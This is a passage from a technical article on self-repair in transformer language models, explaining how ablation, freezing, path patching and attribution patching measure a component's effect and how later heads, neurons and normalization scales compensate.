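The experiment also showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, because it found self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small learned backup heads because of dropout, and dropout could still have encouraged self-repair in that model.

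### From whole layers to single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda thought that smaller ablations might give cleaner results. They measured every attention head in Pythia-1B, an open model from 2023, on 1 million tokens of The Pile, the dataset used to train it. They resample-ablated one head at a time, using unrelated text, and tracked the logit of the token that actually came next. Their measure is

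$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. They then split the result into three parts:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLP layers}} \Delta\text{DE} + \text{normalization}$$

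The two sums are the compensatory effect again, with attention layers split into heads. Rushing and Nanda computed all the direct effects using the normalization scale from the intact run and obtained the last term by subtraction. That term therefore includes the effect of the new scale on every component's contribution.

Ablating a head in the later layers often reduced the logit, on average, by less than the head's direct effect, even when the head was in the last layer. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no other head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Only a change in the normalization scale can explain the gap for these heads. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in several other models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B, all from 2023 or earlier.

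A typical head has a large direct effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest, so averaging over all tokens would mostly measure noise. For their main comparison between models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In a sample of 1 million tokens, that is 20,000 per head.

The filter limits the measurement of repair to tokens that the head strongly and correctly promotes. Rushing and Nanda point out that other components are probably promoting the same tokens. A repair rate from these tokens may not apply to the other 98 percent, including those on which the head opposes the right answer.

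### Variation from token to token

The results were also noisy for smaller ablations. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect hardly predicted the logit change. Head 20.14 has significant direct effects, so later components may be compensating for their loss almost completely.

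Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and ablating the head raises that logit by 0.1, the self-repair is 0.6.

The measure can also be negative, for two different reasons. A head with a direct effect of −0.5 lowers the correct token's logit. If removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is ordinary repair with the signs reversed. But if ablating a head with a direct effect of +0.5 lowers the logit by 0.7, the self-repair is −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components performed worse without the head. They set it aside, but it is part of the head's importance, and averaging over many tokens subtracts it from the repair on other tokens.

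These results rule out a general correction factor. Rushing and Nanda reject the claim that later components repair 70 percent of every late head's direct effect. The Chinchilla figure is consistent with this because it describes whole layers in the middle of one model, on factual prompts, averaged over 15 replacements. Dividing a measured effect by 0.3 would therefore not recover the direct effect of an arbitrary head on an arbitrary token.

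Some of the variation may come from the ablations themselves. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later component responds in proportion to how far the replacement value shifts the ablated signal. If so, replacements taken from different texts would produce different amounts of repair even if the later component always followed the same rule.

### Which neurons do the repairing

The MLP part of the split can be divided further by neuron, because an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Rushing and Nanda did this for the last MLP layer in four models, choosing an earlier head with a large average direct effect to ablate in each. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored 10 percent of the direct effect of head 30.8 on more than 40 percent of the selected tokens. Most of the top neurons had a negative direct effect on the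 answer in the intact run and a less negative one after the ablation.

The neurons that did the most repair varied from token to token. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16 percent of the tokens. A correction that adjusts for a few known erasure neurons would therefore miss most of the repair on most text.

Ranking neurons by how much they repaired also exaggerates how concentrated the repair is. Roughly 60 percent of the neurons hardly changed, and the rest changed slightly in both directions, so their changes largely cancelled. The top neurons' changes can therefore add up to more than the layer's entire self-repair. Even random changes would put some neurons at the top of such a list, so the list is weak evidence of a dedicated mechanism. Stronger evidence is that the top neurons tend to be ones that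 had a negative direct effect on the answer before the ablation.

### Difference, slope and fraction

Because the amount of repair varies so much, the choice of summary statistic greatly affects the result. The table gives invented measurements for one head on five tokens. The fraction repaired is the self-repair divided by the direct effect. The clipped fraction sets negative values to 0 and values above 100 percent to 100 percent.

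| Token | Direct effect | Logit change | Self-repair | Fraction repaired | Clipped fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 120% | 100% |
| D | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −25% | 0% |
| E | 0.01 | +0.10 | 0.11 | 1,100% | 100% |

The same five tokens give very different summaries:

| Summary | Result | Main weakness |
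|---|---|---|
| Average self-repair | 0.30 logits | repair and breakage cancel, and heads with larger direct effects tend to score higher |
| Slope of self-repair against direct effect | 0.57 | tokens with extreme direct effects dominate, and the slope hides the scatter |
| Average fraction repaired | 263% | tokens with almost no direct effect dominate |
| Average clipped fraction | 64% | overcorrection and breakage disappear |

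Token E distorts the average fraction the most. The head's direct effect there is only 0.01 logits, so the 0.10 rise in the logit has little to do with restoring that effect. Self-repair on this token is 0.11 logits, which is 1,100 percent of the direct effect. Without token E, the average fraction would be 54 percent. If the logit on token E had fallen by 0.10 instead, its fraction would be −900 percent and the average would be −137 percent, but the average self-repair would only drop from 0.30 to 0.26 logits.

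Rushing and Nanda ran into this problem when they averaged fractions over all tokens and got results too extreme to interpret. They therefore filtered for tokens with high direct effects and clipped each token's fraction to between 0 and 100 percent. Their estimate that normalization accounts for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect is an average of these clipped fractions. They describe it as an indication that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

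Clipping makes the average stable but changes its meaning. An average of 30 percent could mean that later changes restored 30 percent of the direct effect on every token. As Rushing and Nanda acknowledge, it could also mean that they restored all of it on 30 percent of tokens and none on the others. Clipping can also make noise look like repair. If the true repair is zero and the measured fraction is equally likely to be +50 or −50 percent, the clipped average is 25 percent. For direct effects close to zero, where the fractions are huge and their signs close to random, the clipped average approaches 50 percent.

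Dividing the sum of the self-repair by the sum of the direct effects gives a safer fraction, which is 63 percent for the five tokens. Token E then adds almost nothing to the denominator. This ratio still fails for a head whose positive and negative direct effects cancel, and it does not replace the scatter plot. Even a reliable average of 63 percent is a poor estimate for a single token if the individual values range from breakage to overcorrection.

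### Correlations created by subtraction

Across many tokens, self-repair can correlate with the direct effect even if the measurements are meaningless, because the direct effect is part of the self-repair score. A positive correlation is therefore not enough to show that later components respond to the size of the loss.

Suppose a researcher generates two independent columns of random numbers with the same spread and labels one "direct effect" and the other "logit change". When the replacement output has no direct effect, self-repair is the sum of the two columns. This sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the first column, and the slope of the sum against that column is 1, as it would be under perfect repair. If the direct effects vary twice as much as the logit changes, the correlation rises to 0.89.

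Subtracting one effect from the other works when both come from the same pair of runs and the direct effect is exact. The difference then equals the changes in the later components and the normalization scale. Errors in the direct effect that are not also in the logit change distort this difference. They can arise when a researcher estimates the two effects on different samples of text or uses an approximate method to read a component's output.

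If a head's true direct effect is 0.5 on every token and ablating it always lowers the logit by 0.2, the true self-repair is always 0.3. If the measured direct effect is instead 0.7 on half of the tokens and 0.3 on the others, the calculated self-repair is 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. Measured direct effect and calculated self-repair then correlate perfectly, entirely because of measurement error. Filtering for the highest measured direct effects would keep the tokens with the overestimates and raise the average calculated self-repair from 0.3 to 0.5.

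Rushing and Nanda plot the logit change against the direct effect without subtracting one from the other, which avoids the built-in correlation. With no repair, the points lie on a line with a slope of −1, and with complete repair, they lie along the horizontal axis. Random error in the direct effect still flattens the fitted line, which looks like more repair.

The compensatory effect is less vulnerable to this problem because McGrath and colleagues calculated it from a sum over the later layers' outputs, which excludes the ablated layer's direct effect. Random error in that direct effect would weaken the correlation rather than create one, so subtraction does not explain the 92 percent at layer 23.

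### Heads that work only through later heads

Rushing and Nanda call their focus on the repair of direct effects a strong limitation. This focus leaves out the effects of heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly through later heads.

Suppose a steering head has a direct effect of 0, but losing its influence would lower the logit by 1.2 if no other head took over. When a researcher ablates it, a second steering head takes over and restores 0.9, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives −0.3 − 0 = −0.3, which counts as slight breakage even though the second head repaired three quarters of the loss. The formula compares the total effect with the head's direct effect, but for this head the relevant comparison is with the 1.2 drop.

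Rushing and Nanda remark that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Their measure is poorly suited to testing this for previous token heads, which act by giving later heads information about earlier positions. Another component could restore that information after ablation even if direct effects showed little self-repair.

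### Reading layers far from the output

The further a component is from the output, the harder its direct effect is to interpret. The effect can still be calculated exactly, but an early layer may write information for later layers to process, in a form that has little to do with any output token. The projection of that information onto the answer may be coincidental, and later layers may remove it.

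Ahmad and colleagues argue that every compensating component found so far is in the late layers because researchers have looked for compensation by projecting outputs onto the answer, which works best near the end of the network. But most compensation for a lost answer may really happen late, because that is where the model writes the answer. Measurements of direct effects cannot distinguish between these explanations. One alternative is to ablate the suspected compensator in both the intact and the already ablated model, and compare its total effect in each. The total effect includes what the compensator does through other components as well as what it writes to the logits.

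Another approach is to read a prediction from the model after every layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) did this in tabular foundation models, which predict missing table values rather than words. It skipped, repeated or swapped layers, then compared the immediate drop in performance with the drop at the final layer. In some cases a large immediate drop almost disappeared by the final layer. In TabPFN 2.5, however, performance typically did not recover from interventions on early layers. This comparison measures recovery in the whole prediction, so it doesn't depend on the ablated layer's direct effect, but it requires meaningful predictions at intermediate layers.

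Layers can also be compared without converting their outputs into predictions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers tend to write in partly opposite directions. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). If both outputs are equally large, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. Two independent random vectors with 4,096 entries usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

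The opposition appeared on nearly all tokens in five of the seven open model families that Patrawala and colleagues examined, and it emerged during pretraining. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where direct effects are least informative, so measurements in late layers may capture only part of the erasure in a model.

But these observations come from intact runs, and a negative cosine does not by itself establish self-repair. If the second layer computes its correction from the first layer's output, ablating the first layer would also remove the correction. If both layers instead respond in opposite ways to something earlier in the stream, the correction would remain after the ablation and could make the loss worse. Patrawala and colleagues compared their cosines with those expected from independent layers, but noted that each layer reads a stream containing the previous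 layer's output.

Experiments on a different kind of signal suggest that later layers can rebuild much of what is erased if enough layers remain. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) erased the part of a merged model's internal state that two sets of fine-tuned weight changes produce only in combination. Zhu distinguishes this combined effect from self-repair. It returned to at least 99 percent of its original size after erasure at depth 3 or 8 of 28, but to 84 percent after erasure at depth 20.

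## Freezing later components and normalization scales

After an ablation, a later component's contribution may rise with little effect on the margin, because other components may offset the rise. A researcher can measure the effect by freezing, which means ablating one component while holding chosen later parts of the model at their values from the intact run. The difference in margin between this run and an ordinary ablated run is the effect of the responses that freezing blocked.

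### The procedure

Wang and colleagues treat freezing as a special case of patching, in which the replacement value comes from an unedited run on the same input. It takes two runs:

1. Run the model on the input and store the outputs and normalization scales.
2. Run it again on the same input with the component ablated. Wherever this run reaches a part that should stay frozen, overwrite that part's new value with the stored one.

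The change in the logit then depends on which parts the researcher froze. Suppose that ablating the head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2 because a later head restores 0.15, an MLP layer restores 0.05 and a smaller normalization scale restores 0.10, and that none of these responses affects the others.

| Frozen | Change in logit | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 | total effect |
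| The later head | −0.35 | total effect without that head's repair of 0.15 |
| All later heads and MLP layers | −0.40 | direct effect plus rescaling |
| All later heads, MLP layers and the scale | −0.50 | direct effect |

Studies differ in what they freeze. Wang and colleagues froze attention heads but let the MLP layers and normalization scales recompute, so their "direct effect" includes any MLP response. Rushing and Nanda give an example of erasure in which an earlier component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. If the later component is an MLP layer, Wang and colleagues' method would give the earlier component an effect of $0.3x$. Freezing the MLP layer too would give $x$, though both sets of researchers would call the result a direct effect.

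Freezing can also isolate one head's influence on another, so it is useful for studying the steering heads that direct effects miss. The researcher ablates the steering head, freezes all other heads except the receiving one, and records what the receiving head computes. The researcher then runs the model on the original input, replacing only the receiving head's value with the recorded one. The drop in the margin is the steering head's effect through the receiving head (and through any MLP layers between the two).

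### Path patching

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this procedure from pairs of heads to any set of paths through a network. Their simplest example has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change one path and leave the others alone:

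$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Here $x_1$ is the path from $f_0$ directly to the output, and $x_3$ is the path from $f_0$ through $f_1$. An ordinary resample ablation of $f_0$ corrupts both paths, but if $f_1$ is frozen, the ablation corrupts only $x_1$.

A small numerical example shows how this separates a component from its backup. Let the original input be 1 and the corrupted input be 0. Let $f_0$ copy its input, and let $f_1$ add 1 if its input is exactly 1 and add nothing otherwise.

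| Corrupted paths | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $f_1(1+1) + 1 + 1$ | 2 |
| $f_0$ to output | $f_1(1+1) + 0 + 1$ | 1 |
| $f_0$ to $f_1$ to output | $f_1(0+1) + 1 + 1$ | 3 |
| Both paths from $f_0$ | $f_1(0+1) + 0 + 1$ | 2 |

Ablating $f_0$ leaves the output at 2. Path patching shows a loss of 1 along the direct path and a gain of 1 through the backup.

Every extra layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 layers if attention and MLP layers are counted separately, so it has about 17 million paths, even without splitting attention layers into heads or distinguishing positions in the text. Rather than testing every path, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from a hypothesis about which paths matter, feed a corrupted input to all the others, and measure how much the output changes.

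Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' own test case shows how easily a hypothesis can leave out paths that matter. They studied induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in a two-layer attention-only model. According to the standard minimal account, a previous token head's output determines where an induction head attends, and the induction head's other inputs come directly from the tokens. Keeping only the paths in this account gave a score of 28.2 percent, on a scale where 100 percent means the same loss as the original model on every token and 0 percent is the score for assuming that the induction heads don't matter. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, which often attend to the token at their own position, raised the score to 48.6 percent.

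Freezing later components excludes self-repair from the measured effect only in the components that are frozen. A researcher who freezes only attention heads, because self-repair is most likely to occur there, will count an MLP layer's response as part of the ablated head's own effect.

### How a smaller scale raises the logit

The normalization scale can offset an ablation even when no later component responds, as with the last-layer heads in Pythia. Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect for a last-layer head, whose output is added directly to the final residual stream $r$.

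Let $y = r\cdot w/\sigma$ be the logit in the intact run, leaving out the constant $b$, which the scale does not affect. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta c$ and the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

$$y' = \frac{(r + \Delta c)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\frac{r\cdot w}{\sigma} + \frac{\Delta c\cdot w}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(y + \Delta\text{DE})$$

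where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the old scale. Subtracting $y$ gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) y + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the rescaling of the whole existing logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly magnified. For a logit of 15, a scale ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, this gives

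$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

With the scale frozen, the ratio is 1 and the logit falls by the full 0.5. A 2 percent change in the scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, because it affects the whole logit of 15, of which the head contributed only 0.5. At a ratio of 1.034, ablating the head would not change the logit.

The choice of readout matters for the same reason. For a margin, $y$ is the difference between two logits, so any amount they share cancels. The same ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a margin of 10, but only about 0.05 to GPT-2 small's margin of 2.57 in indirect object identification.

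Why would the scale shrink at all? It is proportional to the length of the stream (in LayerNorm, after subtracting the average entry). If $c$ is the head's output and $r - c$ is the rest of the stream, then

$$\|r\|^2 = \|r - c\|^2 + 2\,c\cdot(r - c) + \|c\|^2$$

Zero ablation leaves $r - c$, which is shorter than $r$ unless the head's output points strongly against the rest of the stream. A head whose output is perpendicular to the rest and a fifth as long as the whole stream gives a ratio of 1.02. Resample ablation instead replaces the output with another of about the same length. If the replacement is also perpendicular to the rest, the stream keeps its length and the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 under resampling therefore usually means that the original output was aligned with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda expect such alignment on tokens that a head strongly promotes, because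 other components probably promote them too.

Rushing and Nanda's measurements fit this explanation. They ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on 1 million tokens and kept the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66 percent of these tokens for resample ablation, 98.75 percent for mean ablation and 100 percent for zero ablation. These percentages don't measure how large the change was, and Rushing and Nanda picked this head because it shows the effect well. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale far more than the other replacements did for one last-layer head, but about as much as they did for another.

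Zero-ablating a head that promotes the correct token can even raise that token's logit. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a single last-layer head can reduce the norm of the residual stream by around 5 percent. For a logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5, that would turn the expected loss of 0.5 into a gain of about 0.26. No later component could produce this gain, so a researcher looking for a backup head would find none.

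### Estimates of the scale's share

Rushing and Nanda estimate the normalization scale's contribution at around 30 percent, which is an average of clipped fractions. Their calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect, as they say when explaining it, but elsewhere in the paper they call it a share of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits and self-repair of 0.3 logits, the scale's contribution would be 0.15 logits, or half of the self-repair, under the first description and 0.09 logits under the second.

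Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller figure when they checked whether rescaling could explain the compensation they observed in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5). The models judged statements true or false. The researchers moved the activation of one or two neurons that carried the verdict towards, and then past, its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much a later neuron's contribution to the margin changed in response.

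If only the scale had changed, a contribution of $E$ would have become $(\sigma/\sigma')E$. Rescaling could therefore account for at most $(\sigma/\sigma' - 1)E$ of the response. It could not reverse a contribution's sign, yet the neurons' contributions did switch from against the verdict to for it. The largest share that rescaling could explain was 4.5 percent, for a neuron in Qwen2.5 whose activation had moved four times the distance between its two natural values. Its contribution started at −2.86 and rose by 6.94. The scale ratio was 0.89, so rescaling could supply $-0.11 \times -2.86 = 0.31$ of the rise. When the activation had moved exactly to the opposite value, the largest share was 0.6 percent. In half of the twelve comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change.

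The 4.5 percent doesn't contradict the 30 percent, because Rushing and Nanda's formula applies the scale change to the entire logit, while Ahmad and colleagues' bound applies it to one neuron's contribution. In Llama 3, for example, the scale ratio reached 1.157 on true statements at the strongest setting, which would enlarge any surviving margin by almost 16 percent. But the neuron under study contributed only −0.04, so rescaling could change its contribution by no more than 0.006.

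The measure doesn't explain everything, though. On false statements, Qwen2.5's average margin in favour of "False" fell from 11.86 to 7.16 when the two verdict neurons took their opposite values, with a scale ratio of 1.024. If the final scale had been frozen, the margin would have fallen to about 6.99. Rescaling therefore offset roughly 0.17 of a loss of 4.87, or 3 to 4 percent, even when applied to the whole margin. This figure is rough because it combines averages, but it suggests that the scale did matter less in this experiment.

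The intervention is a likely reason for the difference. Ahmad and colleagues replaced an activation with a value of comparable or greater size, so the residual stream did not generally shrink, and in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 it grew on true statements. They do not extend their result to ablations that delete a component, and they still recommend freezing the normalization scale for those. The models also differ, but nobody has compared models using the same measure and ablation, so the effect of model size or training is unknown.

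Gong and colleagues tested the influence of the LayerNorm scales by freezing them. Their method ranks heads by how much more ablating each one changes the output once the name movers have been ablated. They compared this ranking with the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 with the scales free to change to 0.983 with every scale in the model fixed at its intact value. Of the 1,064 possible pairs of a backup and another head, the number in the wrong order fell from about 63 to about 18.

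When Gong and colleagues froze the scales, the backups kept 81 percent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from around zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore raised the scores of the other heads, but it did not produce the backups' response. The 19 percent that the backups lost isn't comparable with either of the other estimates, because it is a share of a score based on squared changes in the whole output distribution, and because the freeze covered the scales inside the network as well as the last one. An internal scale affects the inputs to later heads and MLP layers, so freezing it can also alter how they respond.

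| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | resample-ablate one head | move one or two neurons towards the opposite answer's value and beyond | zero-ablate three name movers, then each other head |
| Scale examined | final | final | all |
| Estimate | around 30% | at most 4.5% | 19% for the backups |
| Share of what | head's direct effect, clipped, on selected tokens | one later neuron's response | growth in a squared output change |

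The normalization scale is too important to ignore when an ablation deletes a head. Freezing it takes almost no extra work, and reporting the result with and without freezing shows how much of the apparent repair is rescaling.

### Freezing the backup heads

To measure how much a particular component repairs, Gong and colleagues freeze it after removing the components it may be compensating for. Let $S$ be the ablated set, $u$ the component in question and $m$ the margin. Then

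$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

The result is the extra loss from preventing $u$ from responding. It is positive if the response of $u$ supported the correct answer. Unlike a change in direct effect, it includes the effects of $u$ through later components, so it also captures a backup component that acts by influencing other heads. The definition extends to a set of components frozen together.

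Ablating the three name movers leaves GPT-2 small with a margin of 2.29. Freezing all eight documented backups at their intact outputs lowers it by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore supports the behaviour, but by less than the 1.11 rise in their direct contributions suggests.

This is probably because freezing is itself a kind of ablation, which later parts of the model can repair. When the backups write less of "Mary" to the residual stream, the negative name movers have less to suppress, which would offset some of the loss. Several backups are also in earlier layers than other backups or the negative name movers, so freezing them can change what those later heads do.

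The same problem can make individual repair scores misleading. Suppose a head with a direct effect of 0.5 has two possible substitutes, P and Q. P restores 0.3 after the ablation. Q comes later and would restore 0.2, but only if P does not respond.

| P | Q | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | −0.2 |
| frozen | free | −0.3 |
| free | frozen | −0.2 |
| frozen | frozen | −0.5 |

Freezing them one at a time gives P a repair of 0.1 and Q a repair of 0. Starting with both frozen and releasing one at a time gives 0.3 and 0.2. Neither pair adds up to the true joint repair of 0.3. Single freezes undervalue a backup that has its own backup, just as single ablations undervalue a head that has a backup in the OR gate. Freezing P and Q together avoids this problem but doesn't divide the credit between them.

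Gong and colleagues also froze sets of eight heads that other methods had selected and compared the losses. The table shows how many of the documented backups each set contained, averaged over four samples of prompts.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Documented backups | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backups themselves | 8 | 0.57 |
| Growth in ablation effect once the name movers are gone | 4 | 0.90 |
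| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 |
| A gradient-based ranking of the intact model | 0 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

Freezing a set of heads that included none of the documented backups caused more than twice the loss that freezing the backups did. A large loss shows that the margin depends on letting the frozen heads change, but not that those heads are backups. Gong and colleagues therefore reject the loss as a way to divide up the total repair and as a sufficient test of whether a method has found the right heads.

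Gong and colleagues also froze the heads whose direct contribution to the margin had increased most. This lowered the margin by 1.62, and the selection repeatedly included negative name mover 10.7. Freezing a negative head at its intact output keeps it pushing "Mary" down as hard as before, even though the name movers are no longer pushing "Mary" up. This suggests that the large losses come from erasure that freezing kept in place, rather than from backup that it silenced.

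The documented backups have another weakness as a benchmark, because Wang and colleagues identified them by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set without ablating anything. They found five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact run. Three of the five were documented backups. After the name movers were ablated, the repair measured by freezing was 0.51 for these heads and 0.13 for a comparison group from the same layers with similar effects when ablated alone. This suggests that the repair is not just a product of how Wang and colleagues identified the backups.

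### Why the negative heads stop suppressing

A weaker negative contribution after an ablation is evidence of erasure only if the negative head was responding to the ablated head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Copy Suppression* by editing a single connection. They studied heads that lower the logit of a token predicted by earlier parts of the model, a behaviour they named copy suppression. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, both do this.

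McDougall and colleagues left these negative heads in place but replaced the input they received from the name movers with the name movers' outputs on sentences with three unrelated names. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, and after the edit, the weight on "Mary" exceeded the weight on the first "John" by only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

The negative heads single out "Mary" because the name movers have already written "Mary" to the residual stream. These heads suppress whatever they attend to, so if they attend equally to both names, they suppress both about equally and the margin hardly changes. Removing the name movers therefore also removes the reason these heads suppress "Mary" more. This requires no new computation and no mechanism for detecting that a component is missing.

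This shows how the two heads contribute to self-repair in the task, but not how much. Gong and colleagues measured a combined gain of 1.165 across the 133 other heads, which include these two. The two heads' own change could be larger or smaller than that total.

The mechanism also isn't the same in every model. In Stanford's replication of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that also opposed the correct name less after earlier name movers were ablated. But in the intact run, this head already attended equally to the correct name and the second mention of the other name, so its suppression of the correct name must depend on something other than attending more to that name.

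### Freezing attention patterns

A researcher can also freeze only part of a component. For example, freezing a head's attention pattern fixes how much the head draws from each token position, but the information it copies can still change.

With the patterns and normalization scales both frozen, every attention layer becomes linear. Doubling a change in the stream doubles its effect on the head's output, and the effects of two changes simply add up. This makes it possible to trace a contribution through several attention layers and split it exactly among its sources. (MLP layers remain nonlinear unless the researcher freezes or approximates them too.)

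But freezing the attention patterns discards any effect that works by changing where a head attends. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and "John" a weight of 0.1, and adds three times each weight to the corresponding logit. It then contributes 2.1 to the margin. If ablating the S-inhibition heads makes the two weights equal, this contribution falls to zero. If the pattern is frozen, it stays at 2.1, and the S-inhibition heads appear to contribute nothing by this route.

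Freezing attention patterns would also misrepresent copy suppression. A negative name mover with a frozen pattern would keep attending to "Mary" after the name movers were ablated, even though McDougall and colleagues found that this attention depends on them. Contributions traced through frozen patterns therefore need checking against an ordinary ablation that lets the patterns change. If the two disagree, some of the effect probably comes from steering.

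### States that no input produces

Rushing and Nanda warn that any ablation may put a model into a state that no input could produce. Since the model was not trained on such states, some self-repair may be an accidental consequence of the intervention. They suggest freezing LayerNorm, avoiding zero ablation, or patching paths instead of whole components.

Freezing later components removes their artificial response to an ablation, but it can also create a state that would not arise on a real sentence. For example, if the name movers are ablated and the negative heads are frozen, the negative heads suppress a prediction that no component has made. If a real sentence gave the name movers nothing to copy, the negative heads would have nothing to suppress either.

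How much this matters depends on whether any component processes the inconsistent stream. When a researcher freezes all later components and the final scale, none does, because only addition and a fixed linear step remain. Partial freezing is riskier because the unfrozen components process a combination of values that did not occur in training. The 0.57 for the backup heads was measured with partial freezing, so it could include erratic responses from the layers above them. Repeating the measurement with a different frozen value, such as the backups' outputs on a similar sentence, would show how much the figure depends on that particular combination.

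Even a perfectly consistent frozen run would poorly predict what happens when a component is lost. If the name movers in GPT-2 small were ablated with everything after them frozen, the margin would be about 0.06, but it is 2.29 when the later components run normally. Anyone who wants to delete those heads, or to know whether deleting them would disable the behaviour, needs the second number. The first shows how much of the original margin arrived along the direct paths from the name movers, and it would be the same if the model had no backups.

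## Correcting gradient estimates of ablation effects

Ordinary ablation and freezing both need at least one extra run of the model for each component, which often takes too much computation for large models. Chinchilla's 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron counts separately at each position. Researchers therefore often estimate ablation effects from gradients, because the computation this takes hardly depends on the number of components. These estimates can reproduce the bias from self-repair and add other errors.

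### One backward pass for every component

Attribution patching approximates a resample ablation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on the original input and store every component's output $c$.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and store every component's output $c'$.
3. Run a backward pass through the original run. This gives the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to every component at once.

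The estimated loss of output from replacing a component is

$$\hat I = (c - c')\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial c}$$

The gradient is the slope of the output at the component's intact value, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to $c'$. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the same approximation to the connections (edges) between components.

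The backward pass runs through all later layers, so the gradient includes their response to a small change in the component. Attribution patching therefore estimates the total effect, not the direct effect.

### Cancelling paths

Suppose a component contributes +0.50 to a logit directly, and a later component cancels 96 percent of whatever it writes. The path through the later component contributes −0.48, so the estimate is

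$$0.50 - 0.48 = 0.02$$

This would rank the component among those that do almost nothing.

The gradient estimate of 0.02 is correct, self-repair included, if the later component responds to a full replacement in the same proportion as to a small change. Ablation would then also give 0.02. But if the response weakens for larger changes and restores only 0.44, the true total effect is 0.06. The same error is then 9 percent of the effect on one path and 67 percent of the total. Kramár and colleagues designed their correction for this kind of error.

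*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. In principle, a second-order term accounts for some of the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. But a more accurate estimate of the total effect still includes the effect of self-repair.

A backup that responds only to a large loss has the opposite effect on the gradient. Suppose a later head stays inactive until the component has lost half of its output, and then restores 0.48. A small change doesn't trigger the backup, so attribution patching, which uses the gradient, happens to give the direct effect of 0.50, while ablation gives 0.02.

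The usual workflow, as in Kramár and colleagues, uses attribution patching as a filter and then ablates the top-ranked components one at a time to remove false positives. It would discard a component with an estimated effect of 0.50 and a measured effect of 0.02 as a false positive.

### Blocking one layer at a time

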